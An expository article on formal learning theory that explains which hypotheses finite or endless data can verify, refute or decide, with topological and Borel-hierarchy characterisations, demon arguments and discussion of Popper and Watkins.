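# Formal learning theory of hypotheses verifiable or refutable in the limit

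## When does a finite amount of evidence settle a hypothesis?

Formal learning theory, a branch of mathematical epistemology, studies an inquirer who receives an endless sequence of observations, one at a time, and wants the correct answer to some question about them. A finite number of observations settles some questions with certainty, while for others no finite number is enough. Even then, the inquirer may have a method that is guaranteed to reach the correct answer eventually, though without any signal that it has done so. Learning theorists try to prove which questions belong to which category.

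The theory began in the 1960s with work by the philosopher Hilary Putnam and by E. Mark Gold, who studied computability and language learning. Konstantin Genin's *The Topology of Statistical Inquiry* (2018) recounts that Putnam was generalising Hans Reichenbach's argument for projecting observed frequencies into the future, which was that doing so finds the true probability if any method does. Clark Glymour and Kevin Kelly developed this early work into a general account of scientific method, and Kelly's book *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996) tied it to topology. Oliver Schulte, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory*, worked on how efficiently inquirers can reach the truth, and Genin extended the theory to random samples. Learning theorists grade hypotheses by the best that inquiry can achieve with them, whereas the logical empiricists had hoped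 that verifiability would separate meaningful claims from meaningless ones, and Karl Popper that falsifiability would separate science from pseudo-science. *ToL Introduction*, notes from one of Kelly's courses, compares the learning theorists' approach with computer science, where people accept a fairly slow algorithm once someone has proved that no faster one exists.

### Data streams, hypotheses and methods

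Suppose an ornithologist examines ravens one at a time and writes 1 for a black raven and 0 for a raven of any other colour. If she never stops, she produces an endless sequence of observations, such as 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, .... Learning theorists call such a sequence a data stream. Many data streams are possible, the world will produce one of them, and at any moment the ornithologist has seen only its beginning. The observations can be of almost anything. Schulte and Juhl's *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology* (1996) uses yearly reports from particle physicists, with 1 for a year when they discover a new particle and 0 for a year when they do not.

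The truth of a hypothesis here depends only on the data stream, so learning theorists identify a hypothesis with the set of data streams on which it is true. "All ravens are black" becomes the set containing only the stream 1, 1, 1, ..., and "some raven is not black" becomes the set of all other streams. "Or" then corresponds to union, "and" to intersection, and "not" to complement, and one claim entails another when its set is contained in the other's. Two wordings that are true on the same streams count as one hypothesis, so no result depends on the choice of vocabulary. However, a white raven that is never observed makes no difference to the data, so "all ravens are black" here means only that all ravens ever observed are black. Schulte and Juhl connect this to the ordinary claim by assuming that any exception that exists will eventually be observed.

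An inquirer usually takes only some sequences of 0s and 1s to be possible, and the set of these possible data streams is her background assumptions. A finite stretch of data entails a hypothesis when the hypothesis is true in every possible stream that begins with that stretch, and rules it out when the hypothesis is false in every such stream.

A method is a rule that gives an output after each finite stretch of data. In *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, Kelly and Schulte (1995) let a method output 1 for "true", 0 for "false" and a question mark for "no verdict yet". They judge a method by its outputs on every possible data stream, because success on a single stream is trivial. A rule that ignores the data and always outputs 1 is correct on every stream where the hypothesis is true.

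### Verifiable, refutable and decidable hypotheses

A hypothesis is verifiable if every possible data stream on which it is true contains a finite stretch that entails it. It is refutable if every possible data stream on which it is false contains a finite stretch that rules it out. A hypothesis that is both is decidable.

"Some raven is not black" is verifiable because, if it is true, a non-black raven eventually appears, and that one observation establishes it. It is not refutable, because even if every raven is black, no finite number of black ravens rules out a white one later. For the same reasons, "All ravens are black" is refutable but not verifiable. "The first raven is black" is decidable, since one observation settles it either way. The definitions do not limit how many observations verification or refutation may take. If a white raven does eventually appear, an observer who has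 seen fifty black ones cannot tell in advance whether it will be the next bird or the three-billionth.

A running program has the same structure. Suppose an observer who does not know the code records 1 for each step while the program is running and 0 for each step after it has stopped. The hypothesis that the program will halt is verifiable, as Genin and Kelly note in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (2017), but the hypothesis that it will never halt is not, because a program that has run for a year may stop in the next second. Whether another program could work out the answer from the code is a separate question for the theory of computation. Genin's *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* (2022) discusses both the ravens and the program, and adds a decidable hypothesis for each, that the first hundred ravens will be black and that the program will halt in under a hundred steps.

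Data entail a hypothesis exactly when they rule out its negation. A hypothesis is therefore verifiable exactly when its negation is refutable, and any result about verifiable hypotheses has a corresponding result about refutable ones.

### Combining verifiable hypotheses

Any disjunction of verifiable hypotheses is verifiable, even an infinite one. Let H be the claim that at least one hypothesis in a collection of verifiable hypotheses is true. If H is true on a data stream, then some member of the collection is true on it. Since that member is verifiable, some finite beginning of the stream entails it, and therefore entails H. For example, "some raven is not black" is the disjunction of "raven 1 is not black", "raven 2 is not black", and so on.

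Any conjunction of finitely many verifiable hypotheses is verifiable. Suppose five verifiable hypotheses are all true on a data stream. For each hypothesis, some initial segment of the stream entails it, perhaps of length 3 for one and 700 for another. The longest of these five segments contains the others, so it entails all five hypotheses.

A conjunction of infinitely many verifiable hypotheses may not be verifiable, because no finite number of observations may be enough to verify all of them. "Raven 1 is black" takes one observation to verify, "raven 2 is black" takes two, and "raven *n* is black" takes *n*. No finite number of observations verifies their conjunction, "all ravens are black". Genin makes the same point with an example from David Hume, in which an inquirer can verify that bread will go on nourishing people for any given number of days, but not that it will do so forever.

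A tautology is trivially verifiable because any data entail it, and so is a contradiction, because it is true on no data stream and therefore never has to be verified.

A topology on a space is a family of subsets that contains the empty set, the whole space, all unions of its members and all intersections of finitely many of its members. The members are called open sets, and their complements are called closed sets. A set that is both open and closed is clopen, and a set can also be neither. Topologists devised these notions to study limits and continuity without relying on distances, and did not have evidence in mind. Genin credits the discovery that verifiable propositions obey the same axioms to the computer scientists Samson Abramsky and Steven Vickers and to Kelly.

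### Why verifiable means open

For sequences of observations the topology is easy to picture. Take yes/no data, and write B(1,0) for the set of all data streams that begin with 1, 0:

```
start ──┬── 0 ── ...
        │
        └── 1 ──┬── 0 ──┬── 0 ── ...  ┐
                │       │             ├  B(1,0)
                │       └── 1 ── ...  ┘
                │
                └── 1 ── ...
```

Each path through the tree is a data stream, and B(1,0) is the set of all streams that begin with 1, 0. Sets of this kind, one for each finite beginning, are the basic open sets, and a set is open when it is a union of basic open sets. "Some raven is not black" is the union of B(0), B(1,0), B(1,1,0), B(1,1,1,0) and so on, one for each position where the first nonblack raven could appear. This union contains every stream except the one with only 1s.

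*Theorem.* A hypothesis is verifiable exactly when it is open, refutable exactly when it is closed, and decidable exactly when it is clopen.

The proof of the first part uses the fact that a beginning *e* entails H exactly when B(*e*) lies inside H. Suppose that H is verifiable. Then every stream in H has a beginning *e* that entails H, so the stream lies in a basic open set B(*e*) inside H. H is the union of these basic open sets and is therefore open. Conversely, suppose that H is a union of basic open sets. Any stream in H lies in one of them, say B(*e*). Since B(*e*) is inside H, *e* entails H, and an inquirer who follows that stream will have verified H by the time she has seen *e*.

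The definition of "verifiable" already refers to entailment, but Genin proves that no method can reach certainty without it. A method is infallible if it never gives a false verdict on any possible stream. Suppose that an infallible method eventually answers "true" on every stream on which H is true, but that H is not open. Then there is a stream on which H is true although no beginning of it entails H. On that stream the method answers "true" after some beginning *e*. Because *e* does not entail H, another possible stream starts with *e* and makes H false. The method gives the same answer on that stream and is wrong, which contradicts its infallibility. Conversely, suppose that H is open and a method gives no verdict until the data entail H, then answers "true". This method is infallible and succeeds wherever H is true, so waiting for entailment is as good as any infallible method.

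The second part follows by taking complements. H is refutable when its negation is verifiable. This means the complement of H is open, so H is closed. The third part combines the other two.

Schulte and Juhl also define closed sets using limit points. A data stream is a limit point of H if the data along it never rule H out, and a set is closed when it contains all its limit points. If H lacks one of its limit points, then H is false on that stream but the data never refute it. For example, the stream of black ravens is a limit point of "some raven is not black", which is false on that stream. Genin, following Popper, says that such a hypothesis poses the problem of metaphysics on that stream. A hypothesis poses the problem of induction on a stream where it is true but the data never entail it, as "all ravens are black" does on the same stream. Closed hypotheses never pose the problem of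 metaphysics, and open ones never pose the problem of induction.

### What background assumptions do

Whether finite evidence can verify or refute a hypothesis depends on which data streams are possible. The philosopher Nelson Goodman defined an emerald as "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain time, or blue and not examined before then. With the time set at the third observation, "all emeralds are grue" is true only if the data stream is green, green, then blue for ever. If any sequence of greens and blues is possible, this hypothesis is refutable but not verifiable, like "all ravens are black", because the next emerald could be green however many blue ones have been observed.

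The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Basic Formal Definitions* adds the assumption for this example that the colour changes at most once, and only from green to blue. This makes the claim decidable after three observations. If the first three emeralds are green, green and blue, all later ones must be blue and the claim is true. Otherwise it is false. "All emeralds are green" remains refutable but not verifiable, because the change might always come later. It too becomes decidable if the inquirer assumes that any change must come within the first thousand observations.

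The same applies to the hypothesis that a program never halts. A computer with a fixed memory and no outside input has a finite number of states. If the observer knows that this number is at most *N*, the hypothesis is decidable, because a program still running after *N* steps must have repeated a state and will loop forever.

The inquirer's conclusion depends heavily on an assumption of this kind, which she does not get from the data stream she uses it to interpret. Patrick Suppes, in his *Review of Kevin Kelly, The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*, called the idea Kantian in spirit because the scientist treats the background assumptions of an investigation as a priori, and the logic of inquiry is relative to them. The inquirer's certainty is also relative to them. If a green emerald turns up after the blue one, the inquirer who had settled on "grue" was wrong, and the theorem did not rule out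 her error because it covered only the streams she had thought possible.

### Refutability and Popper's falsifiability

Popper required that a scientific statement be "capable of conflicting with possible, or conceivable observations", which is a weaker condition than refutability. The Stanford entry gives the example "the first raven is black and some other raven is not". This hypothesis conflicts with a possible observation, a white first raven, so it meets Popper's requirement as worded. But it is not refutable. If all ravens are black, the hypothesis is false, yet no finite amount of data rules it out, because the next raven could always be non-black. The hypothesis is verifiable, because it is a conjunction of two verifiable claims.

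A hypothesis can be refutable without being falsifiable in Popper's sense. Schulte and Juhl point out that a tautology is trivially refutable, since the data would rule it out if it were false. But it is never false, so no observation conflicts with it. They say that a hypothesis has a critical test if some finite stretch of data would rule it out. They also consider a stricter reading of Popper, which requires that, whatever the data so far, some continuation would rule the hypothesis out. "The first raven is black and some other raven is not" fails this stricter demand, because once the first raven has proved black, no further finite stretch of data can rule it out.

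A hypothesis can face an endless supply of critical tests and still not be refutable. Schulte and Juhl's example is "no swan is gray, but at least one swan is black". A gray swan would refute it, but if all swans are white, the hypothesis is false and still passes every test. They say the same of "there are exactly 37 elementary particles". A thirty-eighth particle would refute it, but if there are only thirty, no data would. Popper's demand ensures that a theory runs a risk of being refuted, while refutability guarantees that the inquirer will find out if the theory is false.

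Refutability, as defined here, sets no limit on how long an inquirer might wait for the decisive experiment. Dale (2022), in *Logical Interrogations of Theory and Evidence*, raises the same objection to a demand for endless critical tests. Some hypotheses are neither refutable nor verifiable. "There are only finitely many elementary particles" has no critical test, because the discoveries might stop however many particles have been found. It is not verifiable either, because another particle might appear after any number of years without one. As a set of data streams, it is therefore neither open nor closed. Genin argues that hypotheses of this sort, which are common wherever scientists ask about causes, should not count as unscientific.

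## What can be settled only in the limit?

No finite amount of data can verify "all ravens are black", so a method guaranteed to reach the correct verdict must give answers that go beyond the data.

### Two ways of watching ravens

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a bold ornithologist with a sceptical one. After the first black raven, the bold one answers "all ravens are black". She keeps this answer unless a raven of another colour appears, and then she switches for good to "not all ravens are black". The sceptic says only what her data entail, so she gives no answer until a raven of another colour appears, and then she also answers "not all ravens are black".

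If some observed raven is not black, the bold ornithologist and the sceptic both end up with the correct answer. If all of them are black, the bold ornithologist is right from the first bird onwards, while the sceptic never answers the question. This comparison assumes only that the inquirer wants the correct answer. It does not assume that nature is uniform, and the sceptic may be right that the next raven could always be white.

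On a data stream that makes a hypothesis true but never entails it, an inquirer must either risk error or suspend judgment forever, so a sceptic cannot do better than suspend judgment without giving up her scepticism.

### Three kinds of success

A method settles on a verdict along a data stream if, from some stage on, it gives that verdict after every observation. Learning theorists use this to define three weaker counterparts of "verifiable", "refutable" and "decidable":

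- A hypothesis is verifiable in the limit if some method settles on "true" on exactly those possible streams where the hypothesis is true.
- It is refutable in the limit if some method settles on "false" on exactly those possible streams where it is false.
- It is decidable in the limit if some method settles on "true" wherever it is true and on "false" wherever it is false.

If a hypothesis is false, a method that verifies it in the limit may settle on "false" or switch between "true" and "false" for ever, but it must not settle on "true". None of the definitions limits how many errors a method makes before it settles, or requires any sign that it has settled.

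The bold ornithologist decides "all ravens are black" in the limit by answering "true" until the data rule the hypothesis out, then "false". The same rule works for every refutable hypothesis. For a verifiable hypothesis, an inquirer can answer "false" until the data entail it, then "true". Some hypotheses that are neither verifiable nor refutable are also decidable in the limit. Schulte and Juhl give the example "there are between one and three other intelligent life forms in the universe", investigated by an exhaustive space mission. The crew can answer "false" until they find one, "true" while they have found one to three, and "false" again if they find a fourth.

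If each observation has only finitely many possible values and every sequence of them is possible, then every decidable hypothesis has a deadline, a number *t* fixed in advance such that *t* observations always decide it. Otherwise, for every length, some data sequence of that length would leave the hypothesis undecided. These sequences would form a tree with infinitely many nodes and finitely many branches at each node, and such a tree has an endless path. Data along that path would never decide the hypothesis, so it would not be decidable. Decidability in the limit guarantees no such deadline. The hypothesis that all ravens are black is decidable in the limit, but the first white raven can appear at any stage.

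### Which hypotheses are verifiable in the limit?

The Borel hierarchy ranks sets by how many alternating countable unions and intersections are needed to build them from open sets. A union or intersection is countable if the sets it combines can be put in a list. The first level contains the open sets, written Σ1, and the closed sets, written Π1. The second level contains the Σ2 sets, which are countable unions of closed sets, and the Π2 sets, which are countable intersections of open sets. The complement of a Σ2 set is a Π2 set, and vice versa.

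*Theorem.* For sequences of observations, a hypothesis is verifiable in the limit exactly when it is Σ2, refutable in the limit exactly when it is Π2, and decidable in the limit exactly when it is both Σ2 and Π2.

To prove the first part, start with a hypothesis H that is the union of closed sets C1, C2, C3 and so on. Each of these is a refutable hypothesis, and H is true if at least one of them is. The inquirer starts by holding C1 and does the following after each observation:

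1. If the data have not ruled out the set she holds, she answers "true".
2. If they have just ruled it out, she answers "false" once, as a withdrawal, and moves to the first set in the list that the data have not ruled out.
3. If the data have ruled out every set in the list, she answers "false" from then on.

Suppose H is true, and let C5 be the first set in the list that contains the stream. C1 to C4 are closed and do not contain the stream, so the data eventually rule them out. The data never rule out C5, so the inquirer stops there and answers "true" forever. If H is false, no set in the list contains the stream, so the data eventually rule out each set she holds. She therefore either withdraws infinitely often or reaches step 3, and she does not settle on "true" in either case.

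For the converse, take any method that verifies H in the limit. Let S*n* be the set of streams on which the method answers "true" at every stage from *n* onwards. If a stream is not in S*n*, the method gives some other answer at some stage *m* ≥ *n*. That answer depends only on the first *m* observations, so every stream that begins with those observations is also outside S*n*. S*n* is therefore closed. H is true exactly when the method settles on "true", that is, when the stream belongs to some S*n*, so H is a countable union of closed sets.

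The second part of the theorem follows by exchanging "true" and "false", since an inquirer refutes H in the limit when she verifies its negation in the limit. For the third part, suppose that H is the union of closed sets C1, C2, ... and that its negation is the union of closed sets D1, D2, .... The inquirer lists them as C1, D1, C2, D2, and so on. At each stage she picks the first set that the data have not ruled out, and answers "true" if it is a C and "false" if it is a D. The stream belongs to some set in the list, so she eventually settles on one set, which gives the correct verdict. Conversely, a method that decides H in the limit both verifies and refutes it in the limit.

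### Finitely many and infinitely many 1s

Take yes/no data with every sequence possible, and consider the hypothesis "there are only finitely many 1s". It is the union of "there are no 1s", "there is at most one 1", "there are at most two 1s", and so on. Each of these is refutable, because one 1 too many rules it out, so the hypothesis is Σ2. On a stream that begins 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, the inquirer proceeds like this:

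| Observation | Set she holds afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no 1s | true |
| 1 | at most one 1 | false (withdrawal) |
| 0 | at most one 1 | true |
| 0 | at most one 1 | true |
| 1 | at most two 1s | false (withdrawal) |
| 0 | at most two 1s | true |

The learner answers "true" after every 0 and "false" after every 1. If the 1s stop, she settles on "true" after the last 1. If they never stop, she answers "false" infinitely often, so she never settles on "true".

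"There are infinitely many 1s" is the negation of "there are finitely many 1s", so it is Π2 and refutable in the limit. It is the intersection of the open hypotheses "there is at least one 1", "there are at least two 1s" and so on. It is an all-and-some claim because it requires that for every stage there is a later stage with a 1.

### The demon argument

No method verifies "there are infinitely many 1s" in the limit. The proof uses an imaginary demon who chooses each observation after seeing the method's latest output. He supplies 1s until the method outputs "true", which it must eventually do, because if the 1s went on for ever the hypothesis would be true. He then supplies 0s until the method outputs something else, which it must also do, because if the 0s went on for ever there would be only finitely many 1s and the method would have wrongly settled on "true". Then he returns to 1s,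 supplying at least one, and repeats the cycle. The resulting sequence contains infinitely many 1s, but the method never settles on "true".

If the method ever stops responding, the demon repeats the same observation forever, and the method fails on that stream. If the method always responds, the demon produces a stream with infinitely many 1s on which the method abandons "true" infinitely often, so it fails again. "There are infinitely many 1s" is therefore not Σ2. Exchanging the verdicts shows that "there are only finitely many 1s" is not Π2, so neither hypothesis is decidable in the limit. Schulte and Juhl use a demon of this kind to show that no method decides in the limit whether there are only finitely many elementary particles.

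The demon is a way of describing, for each method, a possible stream on which that method fails, so the argument does not assume a hostile world. Different methods fail on different streams, and on any one stream some method gives the correct answer.

One can treat the inquirer and the demon as players in an endless game and ask whether, for every hypothesis, one of them has a winning strategy. Schulte and Juhl report Juhl's result that the answer depends on which axioms of set theory one accepts. Under the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis, two assumptions about infinite sets, there is a hypothesis for which neither player has a winning strategy. No method decides it in the limit, but no single strategy lets the demon defeat every method. Under a rival assumption, the axiom of determinacy, one of the players always has a winning strategy.

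### Two unfalsifiable hypotheses about swans

Background assumptions can make a hypothesis decidable in the limit. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an ornithologist assumes that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. No finite number of observations rules out either hypothesis. After 100 white and 50 black swans, for instance, either color may still be the exception.

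Suppose an ornithologist wants to know whether all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. If she keeps her first hypothesis until the data refute it, she will keep it forever, even if every swan she sees from then on is a counterexample, because she can class each one as another exception. The encyclopedia gives a better rule. She starts with either hypothesis and switches to the other whenever more than 70% of the swans observed so far are the other color. If all but finitely many swans are black, she eventually stops seeing white ones and the share of black ones approaches 100%, so from some point on she always answers "black".

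The theorem explains why such a rule exists. "All but finitely many swans are white" is the union of "no swan is black", "at most one swan is black", and so on, so it is Σ2. The other hypothesis is Σ2 for the same reason. Since the ornithologist assumes that exactly one of them is true, each is the negation of the other, and both are decidable in the limit. The general method from the proof alternates between the refutable parts of the two hypotheses: no black swans, no white swans, at most one black swan, at most one white swan, and so on. If she has seen *b* black and *w* white swans, the first part consistent with the data is "at most *b* black" when *b* is no larger than *w*, and "at most *w* white" otherwise. So the method picks the majority color, and white in a tie. This can differ from the 70% rule. After 100 white and 50 black swans, the majority method answers "white", but an ornithologist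 using the 70% rule who had been answering "black" would keep that answer, since only 67% are white.

Both rules depend on the assumption. If white and black swans alternate forever, starting with a white one, both hypotheses are false, but the majority method still outputs "all but finitely many are white" at every stage.

This example also shows that reliable inquiry differs from Popper's procedure of conjecture and refutation. The simplest form of that procedure fails here because no observation refutes either hypothesis. It succeeds if the inquirer conjectures something stronger than either hypothesis, such as "at most three swans are black", and, when the data refute it, moves to the next unrefuted claim in a list that alternates between the two colours, as the general method does.

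### Questions with many answers

In this theory, a question is a finite or countable list of answers, exactly one of which is true on each possible stream. A method solves the question if it settles on the true answer on every possible stream. For sequences of observations, a question is solvable exactly when every answer is Σ2. If every answer is Σ2, the inquirer can put the closed parts of all the answers into one list and, at each stage, give the answer that contains the first part the data have not ruled out. Conversely, a method that solves the question settles on a given answer exactly when that answer is true, so it verifies that answer in the limit.

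Suppose, for example, that physicists assume there are finitely many kinds of particle and ask how many. They can answer at each stage with the number they have found so far, and they will be right once they have found the last one. If they also allow the answer "infinitely many", the question becomes unsolvable, because that answer is not Σ2. The same happens with the swans if the ornithologist adds the answer "there are infinitely many of each colour". A demon can alternate the colours until the method gives this answer, then show only white swans until the method abandons it, and repeat this forever.

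A hypothesis is decidable in the limit only if its negation is also a countable union of suitable parts, and the catch-all "neither of our theories is right" usually is not. Genin thinks this explains why scientists typically concentrate on a contest between two research programmes. That is a plausible reason to set the catch-all aside, but the alternating swans show that it can still be true.

### Evidence without a timetable

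The proofs so far relied on data that arrive in a fixed order, with each uneventful year recorded as a 0. *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems* (Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, 2016) studies a more general setting, where the inquirer eventually observes every observable property the world has, but in any order and at any time.

In this setting, a hypothesis can be verifiable without being a union of closed sets. Suppose the physicists' only evidence takes the form "there are at least *n* kinds of particle". The closed hypotheses are then those of the form "there are at most *n* kinds", together with the tautology and the contradiction. All of these except the contradiction are true if there are no particles. "There is at least one kind of particle" is false in that case, so it is not a union of closed sets, although one discovery verifies it.

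The remedy is to use locally closed sets, each of which is the intersection of an open set and a closed set. "There are exactly two kinds of particle" is locally closed because it combines "at least two", which is open, with "at most two", which is closed. Every open set and every closed set is locally closed. In the general setting, a hypothesis is verifiable in the limit exactly when it is a countable union of locally closed sets, and a question is solvable exactly when each of its answers is such a union. Genin and Kelly add that closed sets suffice whenever the topology can be derived from a distance, as it can for sequences of observations.

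The inquirer now holds the first part in her list whose open half the data have verified and whose closed half they have not refuted. If an earlier part is false, either its closed half is false and the data eventually refute it, or its open half is false and the data never verify it, in which case she never holds that part.

Genin uses locally closed sets to describe ordinary scientific hypotheses. One example is the hypothesis that two quantities obey a law of the form Y = αX² + βX, where α is not zero. Inexact measurements cannot verify it, because a cubic law with a tiny cubic term would also fit them. They also cannot refute it if the true law is a straight line, because a sufficiently flat parabola would fit too. But if the hypothesis is true, the data eventually rule out every straight line, and after that, further data would refute the hypothesis if it were false. A research programme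 such as "some polynomial law holds" is a countable union of hypotheses of this kind, one for each degree.

In the converse proof, Baltag and colleagues have to deal with the fact that the same world can present its evidence in many orders. They use what learning theorists call a locking sequence, a finite sequence of true observations after which no further true observations make the method give up the hypothesis. If a method verifies a hypothesis in the limit, every world in which the hypothesis is true has a locking sequence. Otherwise, one could repeatedly add true observations that make the method waver, followed by the next item from a complete list of the true observations. As in the demon argument, the result would be a complete record of that world on which the method never settles. The worlds that share a given locking sequence form a locally closed set, and there are only countably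 many finite sequences, so the hypothesis is a countable union of such sets.

In the standard theory of belief revision, called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, an inquirer ranks the possible worlds by plausibility beforehand, then believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds that fit the evidence. In 1996 Schulte and Juhl still listed as partly open whether such principles could keep an inquirer from the truth. In their paper's main result, Baltag and colleagues prove that for every solvable question there is a ranking with which an inquirer can solve it this way.

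The ranking may have to contain an infinite sequence of worlds, each more plausible than the last. Suppose that the possible worlds are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and that the evidence takes the form "the number is at most *n*". An inquirer can solve this problem by always guessing the largest number that fits the evidence. The corresponding ranking makes each number more plausible than the one before, so there is no most plausible world before any evidence arrives. Baltag and colleagues show that every ranking that solves this problem contains such an infinite sequence.

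### Limiting relative frequencies

Some hypotheses can be neither verified nor refuted even in the limit. One example is "the probability of heads is 1/2" on Reichenbach's view that probability is a limiting relative frequency. The hypothesis then means that *f*(*m*), the proportion of heads in the first *m* tosses, tends to 1/2 as *m* grows. That is, for every *k* there is an *n* such that for every *m* ≥ *n*, *f*(*m*) differs from 1/2 by less than 1/*k*.

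For a fixed *k* and *n*, the last part is refutable, because a single frequency outside the margin rules it out, so it defines a closed set. Adding "there is an *n*" gives a countable union of these closed sets, which is Σ2. Adding "for every *k*" gives a countable intersection of Σ2 sets, which is Π3, at the third level of the hierarchy.

A demon can defeat any method for verifying this hypothesis in the limit. He alternates heads and tails until the method answers "true", then switches to a pattern whose frequency of heads would tend to 0.6 and continues until the method withdraws its answer. He repeats this with patterns that would tend to 0.51, 0.501, and so on, first alternating each time until the frequency is back near 1/2 and the method answers "true". If the method ever fails to respond, he continues the current pattern forever and the method is wrong about it. If it always responds,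 the departures from 1/2 shrink and the frequency does tend to 1/2, but the method has withdrawn "true" infinitely often. A second demon, who repeatedly pushes the frequency up to 3/4, defeats any method for refuting the hypothesis in the limit.

The inquirer can still do something weaker, which Kelly calls gradual verification. Her method outputs a number between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict, and the number tends to 1 on exactly those streams where the hypothesis is true. Here she can output 1 minus the distance between *f*(*m*) and 1/2, which gives 0.98 after 520 heads in 1,000 tosses. This is a very modest achievement, because no output, however high, distinguishes the true hypothesis from a false one close to it. If the frequency tends to 0.49, for example, her number tends to 0.99.

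Every Π3 hypothesis is gradually verifiable. Such a hypothesis is the conjunction of Σ2 hypotheses H1, H2, H3 and so on, each verifiable in the limit by some method. After *m* observations, the inquirer runs the first *m* of these methods and finds the first one that does not output "true". If it is the method for H*k*, she outputs 1 − 1/*k*, and if all of them output "true", she outputs 1 − 1/(*m* + 1). When all the hypotheses are true, each method eventually outputs only "true", so *k* grows without limit and her number tends to 1. When some H*k* is false, its method outputs something other than "true" infinitely often, and each time her number is at most 1 − 1/*k*. Conversely, every gradually verifiable hypothesis is Π3, since "the number tends to 1" has the same logical form as "the frequency tends to 1/2".

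Background assumptions also help settle questions in the limit. Schulte and Juhl consider a coin whose limiting frequency of heads is known to be either 1/4 or 3/4. No finite number of tosses refutes either value, but an inquirer who always names the value closer to the observed frequency eventually settles on the right one. The same method works for any finite number of candidate values. Without such a list, she can still follow Reichenbach's rule and use the observed frequency as her estimate. If there is a limiting frequency, her estimate eventually comes as close to it as she likes, and Juhl proved that in a certain sense no rule converges faster.

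The quantifiers in a hypothesis help place it in the hierarchy, because "there is" corresponds to a countable union and "for every" to a countable intersection, as *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) also notes. In the table below, the quantifiers range over stages of inquiry or margins of error, and a finite amount of data is enough to decide whether the condition after them holds. Each example assumes that every sequence of the relevant observations is possible.

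| Class | Quantifier form | Best possible result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopen | none needed | decidable | The first raven is black |
| Open (Σ1) | there is an *n* | verifiable | Some raven is not black |
| Closed (Π1) | for every *n* | refutable | All ravens are black |
| Both Σ2 and Π2 | can be written in either of the next two forms | decidable in the limit | There are between one and three other intelligent life forms |
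| Σ2 | there is an *n* such that for every *m* | verifiable in the limit | There are only finitely many 1s |
| Π2 | for every *n* there is an *m* | refutable in the limit | There are infinitely many 1s |
| Π3 | for every *k* there is an *n* such that for every *m* | gradually verifiable | The limiting relative frequency of heads is 1/2 |

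## Why can all-and-some claims be neither verified nor refuted?

The philosopher John Watkins introduced the name "all-and-some" in *Between Analytic and Empirical* (1957) for claims such as "there are infinitely many 1s". His own examples include "every event has a cause" and "every substance has a solvent".

### Haunted universes

Watkins compared such claims with the claim that a house is haunted. Hearing rustling during a night there gives the claim some support, but hearing nothing does not refute it, because ghosts are often invisible. Similarly, discovering the cause of an event supports determinism, but a scientist who fails to find one can always blame her own ignorance. Watkins called the more influential claims of this kind "haunted-universe doctrines".

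He was arguing against the logical empiricists, who held that every genuine statement is either empirical or analytic (true or false by logic and definitions alone). "Every substance has a solvent" is not empirical by their standard, since no finite set of observations conflicts with it. But it is not analytic either, because it conflicts with the refutable hypothesis "gold is insoluble". A chemist who accepts that every substance has a solvent will keep looking for something that dissolves gold.

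Popper (1959) discussed such statements in his work on probability in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. If a coin has some chance of landing heads and some of landing tails, then after every toss there will be a later head and a later tail. Popper observed that nobody can falsify this, because the next head may take any length of time to arrive, and nobody can verify it, because it covers every toss. In a footnote to the English edition, he added that the all-and-some form alone does not cause the difficulty. "Every head is followed immediately by a tail" also has that form, but two heads in a row would falsify it. The difficulty arises when nothing limits how late the required event may come.

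Carl Hempel, a leading logical empiricist, had used the solvent example to argue that Popper's criterion was too narrow. He agreed that no observations entail or contradict the statement, but he thought that they could confirm or disconfirm it. Watkins accepted that they could confirm it, but not that they could disconfirm it. One observation of a substance dissolving shows that it is soluble, but no number of failures shows that it is insoluble. A lump of sugar that fails to dissolve in a glass of water does not even show that sugar is insoluble in water. Hempel answered in *Empirical Statements And Falsifiability* (1958) that on his theory observations can disconfirm whatever they can confirm, by confirming its negation. Watkins replied in *A Rejoinder To Professor Hempel's Reply* (1958) that no observations confirm the negation in this case, "an insoluble substance exists".

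The argument that all-and-some claims can be neither verified nor refuted concerns what a finite set of observations can support. An inquirer who never stops observing can refute such a claim in the limit, but she cannot verify it in the limit.

### Does every situation have a safe action?

Suppose an inquirer faces situations s1, s2, s3 and so on, and in each of them she can take any of the actions a1, a2, a3 and so on. She wants to know whether every situation has at least one safe action. One trial shows whether an action is safe or harmful in a given situation. She can return to a situation after a harmful trial, which real situations do not always allow. Her trials follow a fixed order that eventually reaches every pair, such as this one, where the numbers give the order of the trials:

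| | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| s2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| s3 | 6 | 9 | 13 | 18 |
| s4 | 10 | 14 | 19 | 25 |

If she writes 1 for "safe" and 0 for "harmful", her data stream can be any sequence of 0s and 1s.

No finite amount of data can verify the claim, because after any number of trials there are situations she has not reached, and in one of them every action may be harmful. No finite amount can refute it either, because she has tried only finitely many actions in each situation, and an untried one may be safe. Both arguments hold whatever results she has had. The claim therefore fails even Popper's looser test, which requires only that some possible observation conflict with it. In Genin's terms, it poses the problem of induction on every stream where it is true and the problem of metaphysics on every stream where it is false.

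For a single situation, "some action is safe in s3" is open, because one safe trial establishes it. The whole claim is the conjunction of these open hypotheses, one for each situation, so it is Π2 and some method refutes it in the limit. One such method is to watch the first situation in which she has not yet found a safe action. She answers "true" when the watched situation has just changed, and "false" otherwise:

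| Trial | Pair | Result | Situation she watches afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s1, a1 | harmful | s1 | false |
| 2 | s1, a2 | safe | s2 | true |
| 3 | s2, a1 | harmful | s2 | false |
| 4 | s1, a3 | harmful | s2 | false |
| 5 | s2, a2 | harmful | s2 | false |
| 6 | s3, a1 | safe | s2 | false |
| 7 | s1, a4 | safe | s2 | false |
| 8 | s2, a3 | safe | s4 | true |

At trial 8 she skips s3, because she found a safe action there at trial 6.

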